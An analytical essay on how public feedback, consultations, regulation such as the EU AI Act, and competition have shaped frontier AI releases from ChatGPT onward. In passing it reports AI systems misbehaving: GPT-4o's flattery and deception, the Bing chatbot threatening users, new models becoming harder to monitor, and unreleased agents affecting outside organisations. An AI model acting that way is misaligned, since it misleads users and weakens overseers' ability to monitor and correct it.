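Users kept GPT-4o for six months after winning it back. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before removing it again. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused the company of breaking its promises, and more than 21,000 people signed a petition, but OpenAI removed the model anyway. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users responded by building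 their own versions.

OpenAI's main reason for retiring GPT-4o was that only 0.1% of users still chose it on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If that percentage includes people on the free plan, who couldn't choose the model, it understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could. But OpenAI also had reason to ignore the petition, because several wrongful-death lawsuits mention GPT-4o, as Small (2026) notes in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*. The people who loved the model and the families who blamed it for a death wanted opposite things, and OpenAI couldn't choose between them by counting signatures.

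### Copyright in Sora, autumn 2025

OpenAI launched its video app, Sora, on 30 September 2025. At first, people could make videos of well-known film and television characters unless the copyright owner had asked OpenAI to exclude them. On 3 October Altman wrote on his blog that owners would get finer control over the use of their characters, closer to the opt-in rule that already covered people's likenesses, and that he hoped to share revenue with them. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the Hollywood studios, publicly demanded action on 6 October, so its statement can't have prompted Altman's, although OpenAI had told studios and talent agencies about the opt-out rule before the launch.

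The studios did not need to be customers to win concessions, unlike the people who objected to the two GPT-4o decisions. They had leverage because copyright law already gave them the right to refuse permission to use their work. A translator who is losing commissions has no comparable right.

### Decisions that protest has not reached

OpenAI changed course in each of these cases within about a week, so public reaction clearly matters to it. But the reactions changed a chatbot's personality, which models users could choose, and whose characters could appear in a video. None of them changed whether or when OpenAI trained a more capable system. The company restored GPT-4o without withdrawing GPT-5. It later credited feedback from GPT-4o's users with shaping the personality and customisation of its next models.

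The April episode came closest to affecting speed. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour, including deception and an unsuitable personality, as a reason to block a launch even when test results were good, and planned to let volunteers try some versions early. Those promises could delay a release, although OpenAI would decide when they applied. Altman's support for "pacing" AI development in September 2026 may also be an example of feedback affecting speed, since one of his reasons was to maintain confidence in American AI companies. But there is no clear example so far of a protest stopping or postponing the training of a frontier model.

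Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, according to polls. This suggests that people don't simply care more about a chatbot's manners than about training runs, though a defender of OpenAI might say so. Hirschman's work offers a better explanation, because a subscriber who misses GPT-4o can threaten to leave until it returns, while people who want the whole industry to slow down have no such threat to make.

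### OpenAI's consultations

A consultation could fill this gap, because a company can ask people about anything, including whether to build the next model. In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams testing democratic ways to set rules for AI. It wrote in the announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". But it suggested questions such as when a chatbot should give medical advice and how it should discuss public figures. OpenAI said it limited the grants to model behaviour because it could test the answers by altering a model. The results would not bind the company, "at least for now".

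Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries competed for the grants, and each winning team had to involve at least 500 people. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports fairly encouraging results about people's ability to agree. One team, Collective Dialogues, worked with American participants to produce guidelines on several subjects, including vaccine information, and every guideline had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. Two teams found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI.

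Some teams noticed that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most had serious trouble reaching people with poor internet access. Many found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. A single consultation may therefore be a poor guide to what people would accept a year later, and weak evidence of lasting agreement.

OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team to continue the work, and the team came to focus mainly on the Model Spec. OpenAI published a first draft in May 2024 so that people could discuss it (*Introducing the Model Spec* (2024)). The company particularly wanted to hear from policymakers, trusted institutions and experts, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI posts Model Spec revealing how it wants AI to behave*. By early 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*).

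OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports the fullest consultation so far. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English. HyperAI's *CA‑1 Human Preference Alignment Dataset*, a description of the published data, lists 1,012 participants and 18,384 evaluations, or about 18 each. OpenAI chose the prompts. Participants ranked four possible answers to each one and explained their rankings, but they did not read the Model Spec.

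OpenAI then had one of its models read the Spec and rank the same answers. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher and, separately, an AI system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which went to OpenAI's internal reviewers.

OpenAI adopted some clarifications, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes one that explicitly allows political content written for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants also wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It postponed another popular change, allowing erotica for consenting adults, until it had done more research and product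 work.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support than it looks. It measures agreement with a model's interpretation of the Spec, and OpenAI cautioned that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced that interpretation. OpenAI also did not take the final proposals back to the participants, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them.

In January 2026 OpenAI returned to the same data to find out why people had preferred some answers. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the participants' stated criteria into scoring sheets and tested them on 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before. People preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Hitzig and colleagues offer the data as a tool for studying disagreement, not as a way of making decisions.

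Two months later, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it wanted the transition to AGI to be "gradual, iterative, and democratically legible". Rules that people can read and understand are useful because nobody can object to a rule they can't see, and OpenAI reports making many changes in response to public feedback. But people can read a rule without having any power over it, and staff from across the company approve the final text of the Spec.

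Anthropic and Meta have held similar exercises. Anthropic had a roughly representative group of Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot through Polis, an online discussion platform. It then trained an experimental model on the results (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024), and later used one of the principles in training a model it released. Meta convenes community forums on AI that are meant to be representative of the public, and they inform its policies and products.

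### How much power changed hands

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale for judging such efforts. Their "Democracy Levels" run from L0 to L5 and measure how much of a decision a company has handed over to a democratic process. OpenAI's consultation of August 2025 comes out like this:

| Level | What the democratic process does | OpenAI in August 2025 |
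|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the company decides alone | OpenAI went further than this |
| L1 | Informs the company, which sets the topic and interprets the result | Yes |
| L2 | Produces a finished decision, which the company adopts unless it uses a veto procedure fixed beforehand | No; participants ranked answers, and OpenAI drafted the changes |
| L3 | Produces a decision that the company can't veto | No; OpenAI turned down changes that many participants wanted |
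| L4 | Starts automatically under set conditions, such as the arrival of a new model, and binds the company | No; OpenAI chose the date |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | No; OpenAI designed everything |

The consultation therefore reaches L1, where Ovadya and colleagues also place Anthropic's experiment and Meta's forums. Even L1 may be too high a rating. In 2023 OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and "ultimately" decides. The 2025 participants worked alone, never saw the criteria others wrote, and decided nothing. However, OpenAI did not call the study a democratic process, and it listed many of these limitations itself.

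Companies can reach higher levels when they choose to. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts on Meta's platforms. Ovadya and colleagues rate this at L4, although they point out that Meta did not design the board to represent the public. They also think a company could decide whether to release a model through a process at L2. They think the moral case for sharing power is strongest when a decision has large effects on other people who can't easily opt out, such as a decision about the safety thresholds a model must meet before release. OpenAI did not ask about these thresholds in any of its published consultations.

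### Market research and the case for starting small

VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?* raises a common suspicion in its headline. OpenAI's consultations resemble market research, in which a soft-drink company might ask 1,000 people to rank four samples and then adjust its recipe. OpenAI also published the data and explained some of its refusals. But the most important similarity here is that the company picks the questions and keeps the right to ignore the answers.

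The usual reply is that early experiments have to be small. Ovadya and colleagues warn that taking on too much at once can backfire, and that a badly designed binding process may commit a company to a bad decision. The 2025 results support this warning. Participants judged single answers and had no reason to consider what would happen if millions of people asked for tailored political messages. If their preferences had been binding, ChatGPT might now be writing propaganda aimed at individual voters. OpenAI was right not to bind itself to that particular process.

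This reply gets weaker each year that the experiments stay small. OpenAI's 2023 grants and its 2025 consultation both reach L1 at best, and the consultation involved less discussion among participants than several of the earlier projects. It did lead to changes in the Model Spec, which is progress. But over the same period OpenAI went from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and beyond, so if the public's share of decisions is supposed to grow step by step with the systems, it has fallen behind.

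### Reporting problems and withdrawing consent

Dai and colleagues think researchers have focused too much on consulting the public before release. They argue that democratic legitimacy also depends on people being able to "revoke consent" while those in power are still governing. For AI, they propose a system of aggregated individual reporting. Anyone affected by a product, which may include users' relatives, could report a bad experience. An administrator would pool the reports, look for patterns and act when a pattern met certain conditions. If many people reported dangerous flattery, for example, OpenAI might go back to the previous model and investigate its tests.

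Dai and colleagues' best precedent is the American reporting system for vaccine side effects. Individual doctors had noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and analysis of the pooled reports then helped show that the raised risk was largely confined to younger men. Pooling matters because an authority can deal with every complaint and still miss a pattern across them. American banks must respond to complaints that customers send through the federal consumer finance bureau, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from the complaints as a whole.

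It is difficult to decide who should run a reporting system. A developer has the most information and can fix its own model, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. Dai and colleagues admit that a developer isn't necessarily bound to act on the reports. An outside group can publicise a problem but can't change the model, and such groups often run out of money.

This admission undermines the comparison with revoking consent. A landowner who withdraws permission to cross her garden can lock the gate, whereas a person who files a report can only hope that the administrator acts. People also can't revoke consent they never gave. The proposal would work better as a safety system, and would be useful as one because it could pick up problems that people wouldn't share as funny screenshots. With a binding trigger and an independent administrator, it could also give the public some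 real power over models already in use, but not over models still in training.

### The board that nobody elected

In Tad Friend's October 2016 New Yorker profile, Altman described a far more ambitious plan, in which OpenAI would let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. He explained that if he weren't involved, he would want to know why the people at OpenAI got to decide what happened to him.

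OpenAI never set up that board, and the directors of its nonprofit choose their own successors. When they dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to take him back. The staff, not the public, had the combination of exit and voice that overturned this decision at the top of a frontier lab.

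In October 2025, when OpenAI changed its corporate structure, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a commitment that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board could halt a model's release. Both officials are elected, so this is the closest voters have come to the kind of control Altman described. The committee has a power that no consultation has given the public, but OpenAI's directors choose its members.

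## Whether society adapts between releases

Even if feedback gives the public little power over releases, gradual release might give people time to prepare. In the 2026 principles, Altman wrote that society and technology evolve together and that this "requires time", but he did not say how much. Whether people have enough depends on what they have to change and how soon the next system arrives.

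### What adapting means

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent. The definition excludes measures that change the capability itself or who can get it. Training office staff to recognise scam emails therefore counts as adaptation, but a filter that stops a chatbot from writing them does not. Climate policy has the same distinction between cutting emissions and building flood walls.

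People can adapt at several points between the use of an AI system and its worst consequences. Suppose criminals use AI to write personalised emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving away passwords. The company can hide its employees' contact details, so the criminals can reach fewer people. It can train the staff and limit who may open secret files, so fewer of the emails succeed. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so a successful theft does less damage. Bernardi and colleagues call these measures avoidance, defence and remedy.

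Adaptation is also a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, putting it into practice and measuring whether it works. Bernardi and colleagues call a society's capacity to sustain this cycle its resilience. They expect AI to strain it, partly because AI develops quickly and partly because its role in a harm is often indirect. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. If a new model comes out before anyone has measured the response to the last one, the results will apply to a risk that has already changed.

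The definition also shows why adaptation isn't consent. It takes as given which systems developers build and how those systems spread, which are the decisions the public might or might not have agreed to.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time available for preparation an "adaptation buffer". It starts when the most advanced models acquire a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely available, including to terrorists and criminals.

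The buffer runs out because matching a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Toner concludes that governments can't keep a fixed capability out of the wrong hands forever without increasingly intrusive surveillance, and that they should use the delay to strengthen their defences.

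Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying wide access, and researchers can do so by forecasting a capability clearly enough for people to start preparing earlier. Toner favours both but doesn't promise that they will be enough, because several threats might arrive within a few years, or a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She is also less hopeful about AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience with criminals using new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

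Staged release creates a buffer by giving a small group access first. Iterative deployment creates one only if the company also limits access or builds safeguards that keep working, because the interval between releases is not itself a buffer. If a company put a dangerous capability into a product for a billion people on the first day, waiting three years before its next model would not restore the buffer.

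### Three things "gradual" can mean

People who call the transition to AGI gradual may mean that each improvement is small, that a lot of time passes between improvements, or that the whole transition takes a long time. A developer can easily release small improvements with little time between them.

Suppose a law takes 36 months to go from first discussion to taking effect, and a developer releases a more capable system every 3 months. If legislators start work on the day the first system appears, the developer will have released twelve more by the time the law takes effect.

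Making each step half as big doesn't help if the developer releases twice as often. Legislators would face 24 small steps instead of twelve larger ones, with the same total change in the same 36 months. In general, if capability grows by *r* a month and a response takes *L* months, the response will be *r* × *L* behind when it takes effect, however the developer divides the growth. Legislators can work on several laws at once, but each will still be three years late. If the developer waited for a law after every step, the twelve further steps would take 36 years.

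This example is a bit unfair to legislators, because a law on AI can cover future models, just as a speed limit applies to cars designed after it became law. The law goes out of date only if later models cause kinds of problems that legislators didn't foresee. Many useful changes, such as a software update or a bank's new rule about confirming payments by phone, also take much less than 36 months. Small steps have an advantage too, because people may notice a problem while it is still minor, but this only helps if they can act before it grows.

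### How ChatGPT changed a European law

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, is a good test because ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating it. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed the Act in April 2021. It wanted to regulate AI according to its use, with strict duties for a system that screens job applicants and hardly any for a spam filter. This approach didn't suit a general-purpose model, which other companies can build into thousands of products.

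Volpicelli (2023) reported in *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* that the chatbot was making European rule-makers rework their plan. Dragos Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament who had already wanted the law to cover such models, said ChatGPT had revealed a "blind spot", according to Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms*.

Uuk (2026) describes this as a success in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which lobbied for the changes and had warned about the gap in August 2021. The Council, which represents the member governments, agreed on some duties for general-purpose systems on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, so ChatGPT can hardly have been the reason. Uuk thinks ChatGPT made the gap politically impossible to ignore. The Parliament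 added rules for the models themselves in June 2023. Tudorache told Reuters that spring that members had agreed on the text "rather easily", as ThePrint reported.

This is probably the best evidence that release helps institutions adapt. Written warnings had started the work, but a product legislators could try themselves seems to have made it urgent. The timing was also lucky, because if the Act had passed a year earlier, legislators would have had to reopen a finished law.

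The rest of the process took much longer. The dates below come mainly from Uuk and from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

| Date | Step | Time from ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 19 months before |
| December 2023 | Council and Parliament reach a deal | 12 months after |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 20 months after |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 32 months after |
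| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 44 months after |
| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin | 60 months after |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside other products begin | 68 months after |

EU negotiators had rewritten the AI Act within about a year of ChatGPT's launch. But the Commission couldn't fine companies for breaking the new rules until 44 months after the launch, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-5.6. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

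Legislators left many of the Act's specifics to a voluntary code of practice, which officials can revise without a new law. The lag would have been worse if the Act had contained every detail. More than twenty providers have signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

The EU has begun enforcing its AI Act slowly, but fast enough to matter. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Office, which is the part of the Commission responsible for these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But officials still get most of their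 information from the companies. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) summarises an open letter from campaigners and researchers who complain that the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations and want the EU to be able to check these itself.

### Delayed duties, and what they mean for schools

The rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. Companies needed technical standards to know how to comply, and European standards bodies had until April 2025 to write them. Marcelin and Killmayer (2025), in *AI Act implementation timeline*, noted reports that the work would run into 2026. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the rules were postponed partly so that standards and guidelines could be ready first.

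Legislators postponed the duties much faster than they had created them. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, and the Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026). The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, just over seven months after the proposal. The original Act had taken 37 months to reach the same stage. The change was in force by 29 July, days before the duties would have begun (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

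The EU's delay is defensible, since a company can't sensibly follow a rule that nobody has finished explaining. But the EU postponed its rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months while developers went on releasing models, so the law fell further behind the technology.

The same negotiations also produced a quick success. In May 2026, legislators agreed to add a ban on AI systems that make nude images of real people without their consent or edit the clothes out of their photographs, and it took effect on 2 December. *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes the ban. Unlike most questions about AI, this one involved a harm that was easy to understand and that few people were willing to defend.

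Education is one of the fields whose duties moved to December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A pupil who was eleven when ChatGPT came out will be sixteen by then. Schools can change how they assess pupils without waiting for the EU. A teacher can move an essay from homework into the classroom next week, or ask pupils to explain their work aloud, but an examination board needs much longer to redesign a qualification that universities and employers rely on.

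These changes would mostly deal with pupils who use AI to do their work. They wouldn't help a pupil whom an AI system had marked unfairly, because neither the teacher nor the pupil can inspect the system. Protecting that pupil requires rules for the companies and schools that use the system, so the delay matters more for unfair marking than for cheating.

### Early access for cyber defenders

Society is more likely to adapt between releases in computer security than in lawmaking, because defenders can use the same AI as attackers and can repair software in days. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview to give them time to find flaws in important software before attackers did.

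Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within a month. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Build Fast with AI's blog article *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that outside security firms checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had flagged in open-source software and confirmed that 90.6% were real. It also reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox.

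Repairs did not keep up with discoveries. According to an explanation quoted in Techzine, people could not sort, report and fix the flaws as fast as the model found them. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Mozilla's 271 repairs are an achievement, but even if all of them were among the 10,000 serious flaws, they would account for less than 3%.

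Schneier was judging the project after only about two months. Anthropic explained that the software industry usually waits 90 days before publishing a newly discovered flaw, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available, so that users can update first. This justifies some of the secrecy, but Anthropic could still publish how many flaws its partners have repaired.

The 90-day convention is also a rough guide to how long a useful buffer should be. Anthropic released a public model of the same class in June, within three months of starting the project, though with safeguards that restrict some of its abilities. Google gave selected defenders Gemini 4 Carbon about two weeks before the public, less than a sixth of the 90 days. Two weeks may be enough for a large company to scan its software, but a hospital or a small water company often has to wait for a supplier to write the patch and then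 find a safe time to install it.

Early access helped some defenders, who would have been worse off if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. But the project succeeded because Anthropic restricted access, so it is better evidence for staged release than for the belief that society will adapt once everybody has the product.

### Four models in seven weeks

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). A few months earlier, Google had taken 106 days to release four of its smaller, cheaper Flash models, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Much of this speed is due to competition.

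If Google kept up its autumn pace for the 36 months of the earlier example, it would release about 90 models before the law took effect. That number is misleading, because many of the improvements would be too small to require a new law. For example, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Neon 61 points on its overall index, one more than Carbon. Neon was also about 17% cheaper per task and finished in about 40% less time.

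Google's releases therefore come in small steps and in quick succession. This is probably good for users, who rarely face a big change overnight. It is less helpful for an institution that has to decide when a model has changed enough to need a new rule. A regulator that waits for an obvious leap may never see one, even though the model at the end of the year is far more capable than the one at the beginning. Institutions could solve this by setting capability thresholds in advance and acting when a model crosses one, which is easier if the developer has to wait while they act.

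### What Altman's mistake implies

Businesses have adapted more slowly than developers, and Altman admitted in August 2026 that he had underestimated the economy's inertia. For example, he had expected software businesses to become vulnerable to AI much sooner, SiliconANGLE reported.

For jobs, how slowly firms change supports the case for gradual release. If a firm takes five years to reorganise around AI, its staff have some time to retrain and the government has some to help them.

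Institutional inertia weakens protection against misuse because it delays the benefits of AI and the defences but not the attacks. The budgets and compliance procedures that keep a hospital from adopting AI also keep it from replacing its old, insecure software. A criminal gang doesn't follow compliance procedures, so it can use a new model on the day it comes out.

Slow adoption can also hide how much adapting remains to be done. A company that hasn't yet used AI to replace any staff may seem to have coped well only because it hasn't started adapting. If AI's unused abilities become much easier to use, many businesses could change at about the same time, and the transition would no longer be smooth.

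OpenAI conceded in 2025 that society may not always be able to adapt. If AI spreads like earlier technologies, it said, people would have a chance to adapt and ordinary policies should be enough. But superintelligence might instead develop and spread at unprecedented speed. On this account, adaptation is least reliable in the case where the public has the most at stake. If society found it hard to adapt in the normal way, OpenAI wrote, "typical regulation" probably wouldn't do much either, and developers would have to work closely with several governments.

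### Systems the public has not seen

People can adapt only to systems they know about, and AI companies usually haven't released their newest ones. While the public was getting used to ChatGPT, OpenAI already had GPT-4, which it didn't release until March 2023. The delay can improve safety if the company uses it for testing. But during that time the company's staff know what is coming, while teachers, legislators and most security teams are preparing for older systems.

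This matters more now that labs give unreleased AI agents real work to do. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, describes how some of OpenAI's unreleased agents affected organisations outside the company in 2026. Releasing products gradually could not have prepared those organisations for agents that OpenAI had not released. Brando Benifei, an MEP who co-led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Yicai, 2026).

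Governments can learn about some systems earlier. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that developers register large training runs, report how much computing power they use and share the results of safety tests before release. Officials could then start preparing while a model was still in training, which would lengthen Toner's buffer without anyone having to release the model. Uuk's newsletter reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

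Such reports would give officials more time than the public, because companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. Officials can use a confidential briefing to patch government systems, but they can't hold a public debate about a model they aren't allowed to describe.

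## Whether the release of ChatGPT set off a race

Society would adapt more easily if AI companies released new models less often, and the companies usually blame their pace on competition. Many people say that competition began on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If they are right, iterative deployment, which was meant to give the public time to adapt, also reduced that time.

The claim that ChatGPT set off a race has two parts: that rivals moved faster or took more risk because of the release, and that they would not have done so as soon without it. Internal plans and insiders' accounts can establish the first. The second is harder to establish, because a company that was about to launch anyway would look much like one that panicked to anyone outside it.

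### Google's code red

In mid-December 2022 Google was still defending its caution. At a company-wide meeting, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, then head of AI, replied that Google had similar technology but that wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation. Dean said Google had to move more conservatively than a small startup, CNBC reported.

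About a week later, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, and that Pichai had moved staff from several departments to work on AI products. In January the newspaper described a presentation of Google's plans to show more than 20 such products that year. Google also intended to shorten its fairness reviews and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Pichai later said he had not issued a code red himself, but the presentation is better evidence than the phrase, and it indicates that Google was racing.

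Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bloomberg later reported that employees who tested Bard had called it a "pathological liar", and that one had asked the company not to launch it. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. In April it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, so its reaction went well beyond hurrying out one product.

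### Microsoft, and the money

Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot the day after Google announced Bard. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said, "The race starts today." He told The Verge that he hoped Google would show that it could dance, and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Within days the chatbot had threatened some users and declared its love for a New York Times columnist. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions.

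Nadella plainly wanted a race, but the new Bing is weaker evidence than Bard that ChatGPT caused one. Microsoft has said that OpenAI shared its next model, which turned out to be GPT-4, in the summer of 2022, so Microsoft was probably working on the new Bing before anyone knew that ChatGPT would be popular.

The investment figures are also less simple than they look. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* found that private investment in generative AI, which produces things such as text and images, grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Private investment in AI as a whole fell by about 7%, so some of that money was presumably diverted from other kinds of AI. Microsoft committed a reported $10 billion to OpenAI in January 2023, but according to press reports the two companies were already in advanced talks in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release. The sums have since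 become much larger. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026. That is more than three times the total private investment in generative AI in 2023.

### The chatbot Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It released Claude in March 2023, once other public systems had nearly caught up.

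Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, compared OpenAI with Anthropic in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. The paper is about costly signals, which are statements or actions that are believable because they require some sacrifice. It argued that OpenAI had sent one by spending months testing GPT-4 and publishing an account of its risks, but that the release of ChatGPT had overshadowed it. Anthropic, according to the paper, had shown by delaying Claude that it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release "appeared to spur". The word "appeared" is a sensible hedge. Altman complained to Toner about the paper shortly before the board dismissed him.

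Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the race, and OpenAI may not have known about it. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023), an article in The Atlantic, that rumours had spread at OpenAI in autumn 2022 that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. The New York Times also reported that OpenAI's executives worried about rivals launching first. If these reports are right, OpenAI hurried partly because it feared a release that Anthropic was deliberately holding back. Brockman's explanation, that OpenAI wanted to test its servers before GPT-4, is compatible with this.

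In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that nobody had told OpenAI's board about ChatGPT in advance and that it learned of the launch on Twitter. Altman disputed her recollection of events in general terms. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two later board members, replied in The Economist that ChatGPT had begun as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. OpenAI's managers may therefore not have thought the launch worth mentioning. By Toner's account, though, the board, which had formal authority over the company, had no chance to ask how rivals might react.

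### What already existed

The case against blaming ChatGPT also begins with Taylor and Summers's point about the model. Google had demonstrated its LaMDA chatbot in 2021 and let a limited number of people try it from August 2022. Two engineers who had helped build LaMDA left Google, which would not release it, and founded Character.AI. The company opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August 2022. On 15 November, two weeks before ChatGPT, it released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers. Galactica produced authoritative-sounding nonsense, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days.

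The rivalry is older still. In 2015, shortly before they founded OpenAI together, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if somebody was going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Astral Codex Ten recalls that people worried about AI had hoped DeepMind could proceed slowly without competitors, and accuses OpenAI's founders of destroying that hope. On this view, OpenAI started the race years before it released ChatGPT. Governments were competing too. China announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China less than eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared.

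| Step | Date | What was in place before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Google moves staff and accepts more risk | December 2022 to January 2023 | The technology, but a more cautious policy |
| Microsoft invests billions more in OpenAI | January 2023 | Advanced talks |
| Google announces Bard | February 2023 | A working chatbot with restricted access |
| Microsoft launches the new Bing | February 2023 | Access to OpenAI's next model |
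| Anthropic releases Claude | March 2023 | A trained model that Anthropic was holding back |
| Baidu, a Chinese search company, presents Ernie Bot | March 2023 | Several years of work on language models |

The earlier systems show that ChatGPT was not a great technical advance. None of them led Google to declare an emergency, so technology alone did not start the rush. ChatGPT's rivals learned from it that an enormous number of people wanted a chatbot, even one that made things up. In that sense the public helped set off the race. People who tried ChatGPT out of curiosity that December made it harder for Google to stay cautious, although nobody had asked them whether it should, and few could have guessed they would have this effect.

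It is harder to blame OpenAI for the first few weeks, because its own staff had bet on 100,000 users at most and it could not have weighed the effects of a success it didn't expect. It had less excuse by 24 February 2023, when it promised to change its plans if releases were accelerating an unsafe race. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had announced a race 17 days earlier, and Microsoft was competing in it with an OpenAI model.

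### How much earlier the race came

Something like ChatGPT would almost certainly have appeared in 2023. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI's staff knew from the first time they talked to GPT-4 that it would change the world. OpenAI released the model on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. Pichai said in October 2025 that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later anyway. Anthropic was waiting for another company to go first, which would soon have happened.

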